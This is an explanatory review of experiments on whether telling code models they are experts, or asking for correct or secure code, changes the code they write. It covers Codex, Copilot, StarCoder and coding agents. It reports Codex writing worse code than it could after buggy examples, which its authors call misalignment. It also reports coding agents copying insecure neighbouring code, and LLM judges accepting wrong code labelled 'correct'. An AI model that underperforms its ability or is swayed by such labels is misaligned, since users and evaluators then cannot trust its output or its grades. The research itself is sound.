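# Telling a code model it is an expert, or asking it for good code: what the experiments measured

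## Why a sentence about expertise might change the code, and how the change is measured

A large language model predicts what comes next in a text. When the text describes a programming task, the continuation can be a working program, and many programmers now get code this way. The text a person supplies is called the prompt. A developer can also place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message.

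Besides describing the task, people who prompt for code often tell the model that it is an expert programmer or ask for clean or secure code. Researchers have measured the effect of such additions since 2021, and their results differ on its size and sometimes its direction. Part of the difference comes from grouping together additions that serve different purposes.

An *expertise claim* describes the writer or the model as a skilled programmer, without specifying what the code must do. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues used a system prompt that cast the model as a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. A *quality request* asks for a general virtue, such as correctness. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues tried the instruction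 to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". A *concrete requirement* adds information about the task. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), a security study of GitHub's Copilot assistant, used a prompt for C code that saves a configuration to a file, with a comment that the file should not be world-writable, meaning that other accounts on the machine must not be able to change it.

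The comment about the file changes which programs are correct. A program that leaves the file open to everyone is correct only if the comment is absent. "You are a senior developer" doesn't change which programs are correct, so it can only help by making the model produce a better one of the programs it could already write. This distinction is less clear in real prompts. The senior developer in Jadhav and colleagues' prompt also has expertise in edge cases, which partly serves as an instruction to handle them. A *persona* is any role or identity that a prompt assigns to the model. It can range from a job title to a full biography and can include text of all these kinds.

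### Learning from authors of every skill level

To train Codex, Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories and kept 159 GB after removing files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained little ordinary text. No filter checked whether the code worked. Codex learned to predict each next fragment of these files, so it learned code as people had written it, and Chen and colleagues note that the GitHub data contains "plenty of poor-quality code". *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) likewise lists buggy code among the things a model learns to imitate from internet text.

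But a single file is usually more uniform than the whole collection. If its first fifty lines check inputs and use sensible variable names, the next ten probably do too. A model has to use this regularity to predict well, so it should contain an estimate of what sort of author wrote the text so far.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, invented a world of simple propositions in which A-type authors believe one set, B-type authors believe another, and a third type believes everything in both. Andreas generated 10,000 short, unlabeled documents, each by one author, and trained a small network on them. A simple classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token (a token is a word or a piece of one). When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type documents, it produced A-type text 89% of the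 time. Andreas also describes an older experiment in which a network was trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its units predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and forcing that unit high or low changed the tone of what the network wrote.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) states the idea mathematically. The prompt is evidence about a hidden variable that stays the same throughout the document, and the continuation is in effect an average over that variable's possible values, with more weight on those that fit the evidence. In the paper, the hidden variable is something like the usual order of facts in a short biography. If it is the author's skill instead, there is a reason to expect that "written by an expert" would improve the code.

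It is less clear how strong the effect should be, because the writers Andreas describes differ sharply from one another, and Andreas concedes that real models infer an author's state far less cleanly. A cue that researchers add to the training data by hand ought to work well. Korbak and colleagues scored training text and put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each segment, then used the "good" marker when generating. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the Python version, in which the score measured compliance with PEP8, the language's style guide, and the researchers blocked the "bad" marker during generation. Of the training objectives they compared, this one gave the best trade-off between preferred output and retained ability. Chen and colleagues had suggested much the same for code, which was to label the data by quality and then ask for the high-quality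 label. Ordinary training data has no such labels added, so a sentence about expertise can only draw on whatever link it happened to have with good code in the files.

The Copilot study tested that link early, on a task where careless code lets an attacker inject commands into a database. With a plain prompt, 6 of 25 valid programs were vulnerable. Naming the lead author of a very popular Python library as the file's author gave 4 of 25, naming the study's own lead author gave 11 of 24, and adding the words "in a secure manner" gave 10 of 25. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 6 in 25 and 11 in 24 more than one time in ten, so these figures are weak evidence that the named author's reputation matters. Changing the neighbouring code had a much larger effect. After an unsafe database function, 17 of 18 programs were vulnerable, compared with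 0 of 18 after a safe one. Chen and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with Codex, which wrote worse code after buggy examples. Existing code is much better evidence about an author than a name is, but it also supplies a pattern to copy, so some of the effect may not come from the model estimating the author's skill.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, to show the arithmetic. Suppose that expert authors write code that passes 80% of tasks and ordinary authors code that passes 40%, and that the model behaves like a mixture of the two. Its pass rate is then

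pass rate = 40% + 40% × (expert share of the mixture).

If experts make up 20% of the mixture, the pass rate is 48%. By Bayes' rule, a cue that is three times as likely to appear in an expert's file as in an ordinary one triples the odds that the author is an expert, from 1:4 to 3:4. That raises the expert share to about 43% and the pass rate to about 57%.

Suppose instead that further training has already raised the expert share to 90%, so the pass rate without any cue is 76%. The same cue triples the odds from 9:1 to 27:1, which raises the expert share to about 96% and the pass rate to only about 79%. The cue provides as much evidence as before, but the gain is small because training has already produced most of the improvement the cue could have brought.

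| Expert share before the cue | No cue | Cue three times as common in expert files | Cue three times as common in ordinary files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 57% | 43% |
| 90% | 76% | 79% | 70% |

The last column covers the possibility that skilled programmers seldom write that they are skilled, and that the phrase appears more often in advertisements and homework requests. Such a cue lowers the pass rate. In the mixture that is already 90% expert, the drop is about 6 points, more than twice what a favourable cue would add. No cue can raise the pass rate above 80%, because that is the pass rate of the best authors in the mixture.

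The two rows stand for two kinds of model. A *base model* has been trained only to continue text. In 2023, researchers tried a one-line claim of correctness on StarCoder and CodeGen, models from the period when such cues looked most promising. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further to follow requests and give answers that people prefer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the difference much as the worked example does. On this account, a base model can simulate many characters, and the later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, by reinforcing helpful and accurate answers. If that is right, a user who tells a tuned model "you are an expert" is asking for a character that is mostly there already.

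Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and the 90% figure is made up. Instruction tuning also lets a prompt change the code in a way that the mixture leaves out. A tuned model can treat "write secure code" as an instruction and add input checks, whatever its training implies about the author. Quality requests and concrete requirements can both work this way. An expertise claim contains no instruction, so the conditioning argument applies to it most directly.

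### What the tests and tools can miss

The commonest measure of code is whether it runs correctly. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval for this purpose, a set of 164 short Python tasks, each with a function signature, a description and hidden tests. For each task they drew *n* solutions, counted the *c* that passed all the tests, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* solutions would pass as

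pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a single solution this reduces to c/n, so *pass@1* is simply the share of tasks on which one generated solution passes everything. Codex scored 28.8%.

A solution can pass HumanEval and still be wrong, because the benchmark averages fewer than eight tests per task. HumanEval+ keeps the same tasks but has about 764 tests for each. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) cites a finding that the extra tests cut measured pass rates by up to 19.3 to 28.9% across 26 models. Even a perfect set of functional tests would not measure whether a colleague could maintain the code or an attacker could break it.

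For those questions many studies use a *static analyzer*, a program that checks code for likely faults without running it. Pylint looks for errors and poor style in Python, Bandit looks for security weaknesses, and SonarQube looks for several kinds of problem, including *code smells*, which are patterns that suggest poor design although the code may work. Analyzers take little effort to run and give the same result each time, but they can only match patterns. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that they are good at finding dangerous code that is present, such as a database query built by joining strings, but often miss the absence of a necessary check because there is no code for a rule to match. *SecDrift* (2026) therefore calls its own measure a flag rate, a proxy that can both over-report weaknesses and miss them.

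Two studies measured how often analyzers miss vulnerabilities. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran Bandit and a second analyzer, Semgrep, over 1,355 Python samples. Neither analyzer flagged anything in 654 of the files, but an automated attacker confirmed or partly confirmed a working exploit in 95 of those, or 14.5%. The missed flaws included weak random number generators and weak password hashing. The samples came from collections of security-sensitive and deliberately vulnerable code, so the 14.5% does not estimate the rate in everyday output. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested industry analyzers on 90 vulnerabilities in generated code that a theorem prover had formally established. The analyzers caught 2, and in both cases the rule had flagged a different function in the same code. Such misses can distort a comparison of prompts, because a request for secure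 code may steer the model from a pattern that the rules cover to one that they do not, which would lower the number of findings without removing the weakness.

Some researchers ask another language model to grade the code. These LLM judges can assess qualities that tests don't cover, such as clarity, but wording alone can sway them. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave judges right and wrong solutions to contest problems and added comments that did not affect how the code ran. With the comment "correct code" at the top, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about 35% of the wrong Python programs, up from 19%. Claims that the author was an expert had smaller and less consistent effects. When comments said the author was a beginner, judges rejected correct code more often. GPT-4o, for example, recognised 79.6% of correct Python solutions, down from 84.7%.

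Newer judges have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge İşcan used, was highly consistent when it scored the same output twice, yet it gave 10 of 20 points for substance to a text that contained a method's section labels and no code. If an expertise claim in the prompt leaves traces in the program's comments, those traces may affect the judge's score even when the code is no better.

Exploit tests, in which the tester runs the generated program and attacks it, are the most demanding check on security. For *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark of web application backends, experts wrote the attacks. Some use only the application's public interface, for instance to reach files that should be off limits. Others inspect what the application leaves behind, for instance by running a dictionary of common passwords against its database. A successful attack proves that the program is vulnerable,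 so there are no false alarms. But a program that survives might still fail against a better attack, so the share that survive is only an upper bound on the share that are secure. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate attacks for the same applications, which lowered the bound set by the experts' attacks. The method is also slow, since creating a new scenario by hand took about three hours of expert work.

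### How large a difference has to be

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of variation that affect even a sound measure. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs. On one of the example tasks that Chen and colleagues print, a single Codex solution had a 17% chance of passing, so one attempt reveals little. Data noise arises because the benchmark is one of many sets of questions its makers could have written. Greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most probable next token, reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

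The standard error of a pass rate *p* on *N* tasks is √(p(1 − p)/N). At 80% on the 164 tasks of HumanEval, it is about 3.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. The tuned model's 3-point gain in the worked example would fall within that interval.

Comparing two prompts on the same tasks helps, because a hard task is usually hard under both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends testing the differences question by question for this reason. With pass-or-fail results the usual tool is McNemar's test, which ignores every task where the two prompts agree. If *b* tasks pass only without the added sentence and *c* pass only with it, the statistic is

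χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and it must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Say that adding "you are an expert" loses 10 tasks and gains 5. The pass rate drops by 5 tasks in 164, or 3 points, which looks like evidence that the sentence does harm. But χ² is 25/15, about 1.7, and a split at least that uneven would turn up about three times in ten if the sentence did nothing. With 15 changed tasks, the split would have to be 12 to 3.

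Wang calculates the smallest difference that HumanEval can detect when a model passes about half the tasks. If researchers treat two scores as independent, the scores must differ by 11 points. Pairing the scores by task lowers this to 8, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. A single paired run could therefore just about detect the base model's 9-point gain in the worked example, but detecting the gain of under 3 points would take many runs per task or far more tasks. Testing many sentences also raises the risk of a false positive, since about one in twenty useless sentences will pass a 5% test by luck.

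### Ceilings and control prompts

A benchmark can also be too easy to show a gain. İşcan tested a long system prompt that told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to treat each program as a scientific conjecture and try to refute it. Given only the task, the model solved 95.1% of 163 HumanEval+ tasks, failing eight. With the long prompt it solved 95.7%, gaining three tasks and losing two. Before the test, İşcan had defined success as a gain of 5 points, which even a perfect score would have just missed. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the prompt does nothing. In an earlier pilot on seven tasks, the same prompt had come out ahead by 14 points, a difference of one task.

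The remedy is to use harder tasks or a weaker model, and İşcan also tested a very small one, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B. With this model, the long scientific-method prompt raised the share of tasks with at least one passing solution among eight from 34.8% to 56.7%. A prompt with the same section headings and nothing beneath them also scored 56.7%, and a placebo of the same length with ordinary programming advice scored 54.3%. Nearly all of the 22-point gain therefore appeared with any of the structured prompts.

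Tests of expert personas need the same kind of control. A persona makes the prompt longer and may change its tone or format, and any of these could change the score. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length rose along with the instructions they were testing. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tests professional profiles on science questions, and its design would also work for code. It compares the full profile of, say, a cardiologist with a plain "You are a helpful assistant", the profile's opening sentence alone, a general guide to scientific rigour under the same headings, and the profile of someone from an unrelated field, which typically differs in length by less than 0.1%. If the unrelated profile improves the score as much as the matching one, the improvement did not come from the matching expertise.

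## Codex told to write correct code, 2021

The paper that introduced Codex has an appendix on problems that might persist or get worse as models improve. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to continue a file the way it began, and so to follow confused code with more confused code even when it could write better code. To test this, they placed faulty programs before a task in the prompt. They also added a line asking for correct code to some prompts, so the experiment is an early measurement of the effect of asking a model for good code.

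### Building the prompts

The evaluation used 158 HumanEval tasks. For the first 30, alphabetically by function name, the researchers wrote an extra solution with a subtle bug. They wanted code that still ran but contained a mistake common on GitHub, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. One function shown in the paper is supposed to sort the letters within each word of a sentence. Because of one wrong variable name, it sorts the letters of the whole sentence once for every word. It still gives the right answer for "Hi" and "hello", two of the three examples in its description, because each is a single word.

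A typical prompt contained three finished functions, either all correct or all buggy, followed by the description of the task to solve. The researchers drew the functions at random from the 30 and always left out the task under test, so the prompt never contained an answer to copy. They also ran the tasks with no finished functions. When they asked for correct code, they put the comment quoted earlier, about writing correct code despite previous bugs, immediately before the task.

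Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy functions than when it contained correct ones. Adding a comment that told it to write correct code "helps a little but does not fix the problem", according to Chen and colleagues, who plotted the pass rates but gave no figure for the improvement. Even with no example functions in the prompt, Codex did significantly worse than it could.

The gap between the correct and buggy contexts grew with model size, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the problem would probably persist, and might get worse, with further scaling. But a gap measured in percentage points can also widen because larger models solve more tasks. On plain HumanEval prompts, the smallest Codex model, with 12 million parameters, solved 2% of tasks at the first attempt, and the largest, with 12 billion, solved 28.8%. If buggy examples halved the pass rate at every size,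 the gap would grow from 1 point to about 14, even though the proportional drop was the same. Rohin Shah (2021), in the *Alignment Newsletter*, offered another explanation, that larger models are better at picking up the link between earlier bugs and later ones. Comparing the proportional drop at each size would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### From worse code to misalignment

Chen and colleagues concluded not only that bad examples lower the score, but also that Codex was *misaligned*, meaning that it could do what the user wanted but did something else. They called a model that lacks the ability incompetent instead. Under their definition, a model that produces bad output is misaligned if it can produce the output the user would prefer and can tell when the user wants that output rather than the other one. The model counts as having an ability if a different prompt, or further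 training on a small amount of data, would bring it out.

There is good evidence that Codex was capable of better code. On the same tasks, it wrote better code when the three functions before the task were correct than when they had bugs. Format doesn't explain the difference, because the correct and buggy examples had the same format.

The evidence that Codex could tell the situations apart is much weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little further training would teach the model to detect the comment asking for correct code. They are very likely right, since the comment is always the same sentence. But a model could detect that sentence without being able to tell which of the functions above it were faulty. OpenAI's *code-align-evals-data* (2021), the test material released with the paper, includes a harder test, in which the model is shown a solution with one bug and has to print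 the faulty line. It also includes tasks that test whether the model follows instructions to write particular code. The appendix gives no results for either, so this part of the argument rests on the assumption about further training.

Shah and a commenter also disagreed about the term. Shah liked the experiment because it resembled the failure he expected from dangerous AI systems, which would be able to do what people want but not be motivated to do it. The commenter replied that Codex was built to find the most probable continuation, so continuing buggy code with buggy code was intended behaviour. Shah answered that he cared whether the model solved his problem, regardless of what it was trained to do, and the commenter later accepted the term. The commenter's description of Codex is still useful to anyone writing a prompt, because if the model continues text, the dependable way to change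 its output is to change the text it is given.

### Confusion, copying and matching

Models often do badly on text unlike their training data, but Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be a large factor with the buggy prompts, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common bugs. If the prompts had confused the model so much that it couldn't write good code, it wouldn't have been failing to use an ability it had.

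That is a fair answer to the objection that the prompts were strange, but it does not show why the code got worse. Jones and Steinhardt (2022) showed in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* that ordinary code could also lower Codex's accuracy. Before each HumanEval task, they placed an unrelated function whose one-line body was, for example, "pass" (a Python statement that does nothing) or a command to print "Hello world!". Accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line. On average, Codex copied the line word for word in 81% of its answers, even when the line was "return False" and the function's signature called for another type. A model this prone to copying could write worse code after seeing bugs without inferring anything about who wrote them.

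Codex can't simply have copied whole functions from the prompt in the 2021 test. The correct examples also solved other tasks, so copying them would have failed too. Copying of smaller pieces is harder to rule out. In a second experiment, Jones and Steinhardt showed Codex a faulty solution to the task it was about to attempt, together with the first lines of a correct one. Codex copied a pointless loop from the faulty solution into 32% to 61% of its own solutions, some of which still worked. In the 2021 test, it could likewise have copied a careless way of slicing a list from an example function into its own.

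A model can also do worse after buggy code because it ignores the bug. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put the bug inside the unfinished function by flipping an operator, such as plus to minus. The 2-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, an open code model, completed 54.9% of the functions correctly from clean beginnings, 3.1% from altered ones and 9.3% with no beginning at all. When the researchers read the failures, they found that the model had most often carried on as if the lines above were right. In the 2021 test, the function Codex had to write was clean, so ignoring the bugs would have helped it. Its lower pass rate must mean that the bugs influenced it somehow.

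It remains unclear whether Codex could have written good code with the buggy examples still in its prompt. The comment helped slightly, which suggests that Codex had some ability it wasn't using. The evidence would be stronger if a different wording, or a little further training, fully restored the pass rate without removing the bugs.

### One comment against three functions

Whatever the mechanism, the three complete programs had more influence than the written request. The earlier worked example illustrates why this may happen. In its first case, experts make up a fifth of the mixture and the pass rate is 48%. If ordinary authors are three times as likely as experts to write a buggy function, three such functions move the odds of an expert author from 1:4 to 1:108, and the pass rate falls to 40.4%. A comment that triples the odds brings them back to 1:36, which raises the pass rate only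 to 41.1%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation probably gives the functions too much weight by treating them as three separate pieces of evidence. But it shows how a request can carry information and still barely change the pass rate.

Codex was a base model, so an instruction could affect it only as more text in the file. When a programmer writes that the previous code may contain bugs, it usually does. The comment may therefore have been weak evidence that correct code would follow, and may have partly confirmed what the buggy examples already suggested.

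### Seventeen prompts for one database query

Later in 2021, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* tested small changes of this kind on Copilot, which ran on a model from the Codex family. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues chose one task, a Python function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database and returns the number removed. They wrote a control prompt and sixteen variants, each with a single change, and requested 25 suggestions per prompt. They then used CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, to check every valid program for SQL injection, a weakness that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. They did not test whether the programs worked.

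The two author credits mentioned earlier named Andrey Petrov, of the urllib3 library, and Hammond Pearce, who worked on the study. The researchers expected Petrov's name to help because they thought many people had checked such widely used code for security errors.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Author credit for Andrey Petrov | 4 of 25 | 16% |
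| Author credit for Hammond Pearce | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Tabs in place of spaces | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Spelling mistakes in names and comments | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| New wording for the task comment | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| "delete" in place of "remove" | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Extra comment, "NOTE: fixed" | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Extra comment, "NOTE: fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| "in a secure manner" before the task comment | 10 of 25 | 40% |
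| No task comment | 13 of 25 | 52% |
| Task comment inside the function | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Database login from environment variables | 8 of 25 | 32% |
| postgres library | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| sqlite3 library | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Safe database function above the task | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| Unsafe database function above the task | 17 of 18 | 94% |

The bottom two rows differ from all the others. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* concludes that existing SQL code, safe or unsafe, is the strongest predictor of whether Copilot's SQL will be vulnerable.

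The results in the other fifteen rows are consistent with Copilot writing vulnerable code about 36% of the time under every prompt, with the control coming out low by chance. A chi-squared test of whether all fifteen prompts share a single underlying rate gives 18.7, below the 23.7 needed for significance at the 5% level. The gap between the misspelled file and the control would arise by chance about 4% of the time in a single comparison, but one gap of that size is unsurprising when sixteen variants are compared with the same control. It therefore doesn't show that Copilot took spelling mistakes as a sign of a careless author.

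The author credits are the most interesting exception, because the researchers had predicted that Petrov's name would help. Chance would produce a gap between the two names as large as 4 in 25 against 11 in 24 about 3% of the time. This is some evidence that a name can matter, but it comes from one task and one name of each kind, and the 25 suggestions for a prompt may not be fully independent.

Neither the request for security nor the comments announcing a fix helped here. The researchers had expected "NOTE: fixed" to produce repaired code from open-source projects, but the number of vulnerable programs rose. These increases are within the range of chance, so the safest reading is that the phrases had no measurable effect. However, for three of the variants ("NOTE: fixed", "delete" and the new wording of the task comment), Copilot's highest-ranked suggestion changed from safe to vulnerable.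 A developer who accepts only the first suggestion would have noticed this more than any change in the overall rate.

### Insecure neighbours in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2021 buggy-example test on a model from 2025 or 2026, though it would be easy to do because the material is public. Current models solve nearly all of HumanEval, which leaves little room to measure an improvement, but a rerun could still detect a drop in scores.

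Some later work comes close. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) is a targeted replication of the Copilot study on a newer version of the product. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models real Java files up to a line that had once contained a bug. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. But Guo and colleagues did not vary the surrounding code, and the models may have memorised the old versions of the files.

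*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, kept the instructions the same and varied the code, showing models either the original or the patched version of 200 vulnerable functions. Models that saw patched code reproduced vulnerabilities no less often. A patch often changes only a line or two, so the models may have barely distinguished the two versions.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart. It tested coding agents, which are models that explore a repository, edit its files and run commands over many steps. In one set of 96 tasks, the agent had to add a web application to a project that already contained up to five others with unrelated functions. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing application. In another 20 tasks, taken from real C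 and C++ projects, the agent filled in a missing piece of code at the site of a known memory fault. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it. The researchers then attacked the finished programs.

| Setting | Effect of the existing code on the share of successful, secure programs |
|---|---|
| Web applications, insecure neighbours | 3.4 points lower on average than with no neighbours |
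| Web applications, secure neighbours | 4.4 points higher on average than with no neighbours |
| C and C++ projects | 35.4 points lower on average with insecure code than with secure code |

For web applications, the individual differences are small. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.1 points lower when the neighbouring code was insecure, a difference of about six programs out of 288, although the scores of all three agents in that test fell. The C and C++ results are much less likely to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%, and all five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, lost at least 25 points. But Sun and colleagues had selected tasks where similar code existed nearby, so the effect would probably be smaller for a random change to a random project. An agent also has a legitimate reason to follow a project's existing practices. If no other function checks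 the length of its input, a programmer might reasonably guess that the check happens elsewhere.

The researchers also tried an instruction very close to the one from 2021. It told agents to be careful with existing code and "don't bring in bugs from it". In the web tasks with insecure neighbouring code, this brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached with no neighbouring code and helped GLM 5.3 somewhat, but it made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the C and C++ projects it narrowed the gap, but every agent still did worse among insecure code. A general request for secure code also reduced the harm without removing it. Telling agents to follow the existing code style increased the harm, and for GLM 5.3 it doubled the loss from insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9 points. Unlike Codex, these models are instruction-tuned, but the surrounding code still influenced what they wrote.

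Sun and colleagues also provide evidence on the point that the Codex paper had to assume. When they asked agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average. This does not show that the agents had noticed it while writing the code. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents answered in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own reasons is not very reliable evidence, but here it agrees with the experiment, in which only the existing code had changed.

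## A one-line claim of correctness on StarCoder and CodeGen, 2023

The Codex experiment used a comment to request correct code. Two years later, the open research collaboration BigCode tried one stating that correct code came next. It tested the comment on StarCoder, its code model with 15.5 billion parameters. BigCode had first trained StarCoderBase on a trillion tokens, mostly code in more than 80 programming languages, and then trained it on another 35 billion tokens of Python to make StarCoder. Both are base models.

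Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in an appendix to *StarCoder*. They found that several of the programs StarCoder had written for HumanEval were effectively empty, with only "pass" or a comment such as "Insert code here" in the function body. Every model they evaluated sometimes did this. Codex did too. One of the sample answers that Chen and colleagues print contains only a note to implement the function later, followed by "pass".

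Li and colleagues then tried putting a few different texts in front of every task. The one they report is a file name, solutions/solution_1.py, followed by the comment "Here is the correct implementation of the code exercise". With this prefix, StarCoder's pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 33.6% to 40.8%.

The comment is a claim about the code, not a request or a statement about anyone's skill. But for a model that only continues text, it should work much like a claim of expertise, because both suggest that the file contains good code.

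| Model | Benchmark | Text added | pass@1 without it | pass@1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | HumanEval | File name and comment | 33.6% | 40.8% |
| StarCoder | MBPP | File name and comment | 52.7% | 49.5% |
| StarCoderBase | HumanEval | File name and comment | 30.4% | Negligible change |
| CodeGen-16B-Mono | HumanEval | Comment only | 29.3% | 28.1% |

CodeGen-16B-Mono, a Python model from Salesforce, is about the same size. Its input format has no place for a file name, so it received only the comment. Its score fell by 1.2 points, or about two tasks, which is too little to show that the comment did harm. The first version of the StarCoder paper also reports the score with the prefix on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. The final results table omits that score, though *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reprints it. Most readers of the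 final paper will therefore have seen the gain on one benchmark but not the loss on MBPP.

### Better authors or fewer blank functions

One explanation of the gain is the conditioning argument: the comment shifts the model toward authors whose code works.

The other explanation is that a comment saying the solution is here leads the model to attempt tasks it would otherwise have left blank, even if its attempts are no better than before. Teachers publish exercises in which a task description is followed by a gap for the student to fill, and a HumanEval task looks very much like one of these. Leaving the gap is therefore a reasonable continuation of the text, but the comment makes a gap unlikely.

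BigCode's own descriptions fit this second account better. The first version of the StarCoder paper calls the prefix a simple prompt that "addresses incomplete results". In slides from August 2023, Li (2023), the paper's first author, described "# solution here" as a common failure and presented the prefix as the fix.

The numbers allow it, too. On 164 tasks, 7.2 points is about 12 tasks. If StarCoder had been leaving 12 tasks blank that it could easily solve, filling them in would explain the whole gain. It is more realistic to suppose that the new attempts would pass about as often as the rest. If a share *e* of the answers is blank and the others pass at a rate *r*, then

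pass rate = (1 − *e*) × *r*.

With *r* at 40.8% and a pass rate of 33.6%, *e* is about 18%, or 29 tasks. If only half as many answers were blank, filling them in would raise the pass rate to about 37%, a little under half of the measured gain. Li and colleagues report "several cases" without a count. Fewer blanks could therefore account for much of the improvement, but they could account for all of it only if a fairly large number of answers were blank without the prefix. StarCoder is public, so anyone could count the blank answers with and without the prefix.

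The drop on MBPP also counts against the idea that the comment selects better authors, since better authors should do better on both sets of tasks. It fits the other explanation more easily, because the prefix would have had little to repair if StarCoder rarely left MBPP functions blank. StarCoderBase is a problem for both explanations. BigCode trained it on files in the same format, and it too sometimes left functions blank, yet the prefix barely helped it. It may have left fewer blanks than StarCoder, or kept leaving them despite the comment, but Li and colleagues don't say.

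The prefix may also have worked by identifying the kind of file. The word "exercise" and a folder called "solutions" both suggest short, self-contained functions. Gunasekar and colleagues found that many files in the standard code datasets instead depend on other files or consist mostly of settings and boilerplate. Their small model, phi-1, scored 29% on HumanEval before they trained it on a set of short Python exercises with solutions, and 50.6% afterwards. The exercises, written by GPT-3.5, amounted to less than 180 million tokens, compared with the roughly 50 billion phi-1 had already processed. Phi-1 may also have learned some programming from them, but so large a gain from so little text suggests that base models often do badly on HumanEval for reasons other than a lack of skill.

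### A file name, a comment and a lower temperature

The StarCoder prompt that added the comment also added a file name. During training, BigCode had put each file's name before its code one time in five, after a special marker, so StarCoder had learned which kinds of code go with which names. It had no comparable training on comments about correct implementations. In a forum thread, *Prompting of different code languages?*, a member of BigCode recommended file names to a user whose prompts kept failing outside Python, because the file extension indicates the programming language. HumanEval tasks are already recognisably Python, so the extension adds nothing there, but the folder name might help. CodeGen did not improve with the comment alone, as one would expect if the file name caused most of StarCoder's improvement, but CodeGen also had different training data.

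BigCode marked files in the same way with their number of GitHub stars, in five bands from none to over a thousand. Users give stars to projects they like, so the star count is the closest thing to a quality label in StarCoder's training data. The prefix did not include a star count, which would have tested the conditioning argument more directly.

The temperature also changed, from 0.2 for the HumanEval score without the prefix to 0.1 for the score with it. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at a lower temperature the model gives its most probable answers more often. This helps on tasks where the most probable answer is right and hurts where it is wrong or blank. The effect of such a small change is probably modest, but the appendix gives no score for StarCoder at 0.1 without the prefix. Separating the three changes would require running the model with neither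 part of the prefix, with each part alone and with both, all at the same temperature.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gain. Li and colleagues generated 200 programs per task for open models, and 7.2 points is more than the 2 to 4 that Wang calculated as detectable in paired comparisons over many runs. A greater worry is that Li and colleagues found the prefix by trial and report its score on the benchmark that prompted the search. When the best of several attempts is chosen this way, part of its lead is usually luck on those particular tasks. A fair check would use tasks that played no part in the choice. MBPP comes closest to that, and the score went down there. Li and colleagues warn that such prefixes are "typically model-specific" and that some other prefix might help CodeGen.

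### Claims about security, and labels added in training

A second experiment also tested a one-line claim on a CodeGen model, this time about security. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version 18 short tasks in Python and C, each of which can easily lead to a known weakness. Without any cue, 59.1% of the programs were secure according to CodeQL. They then added the comment "The following code is secure", or the same comment with "vulnerable" in place of "secure". Neither comment gave them any control over the security of the code.

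He and Vechev got much more secure code from the same model by training a short sequence of numbers to go before the prompt in place of words. They trained it on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs and left the model itself unchanged. With this sequence, 92.3% of the programs were secure. Some of the improvement may come from new knowledge in the training pairs. But the sequence is only about a thousandth of the size of the model, so it seems likely that CodeGen could already write much of the safer code and that the English sentence did not make it do so.

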